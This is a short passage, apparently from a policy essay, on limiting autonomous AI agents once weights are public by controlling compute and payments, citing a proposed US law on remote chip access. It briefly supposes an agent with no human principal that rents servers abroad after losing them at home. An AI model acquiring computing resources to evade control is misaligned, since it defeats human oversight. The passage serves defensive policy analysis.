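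Once weights are public, the remaining defence is to control the payments and computing power that agents need. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a proposed US law, the Remote Access Security Act, that would restrict remote access to advanced chips. Its sponsors want to stop companies linked to foreign adversaries from renting restricted chips, but a cloud company that had to check its customers might also notice a customer with no person behind it. The incident channel could help even without an agreement on release, because an agent that loses its servers in one country can rent more in another.
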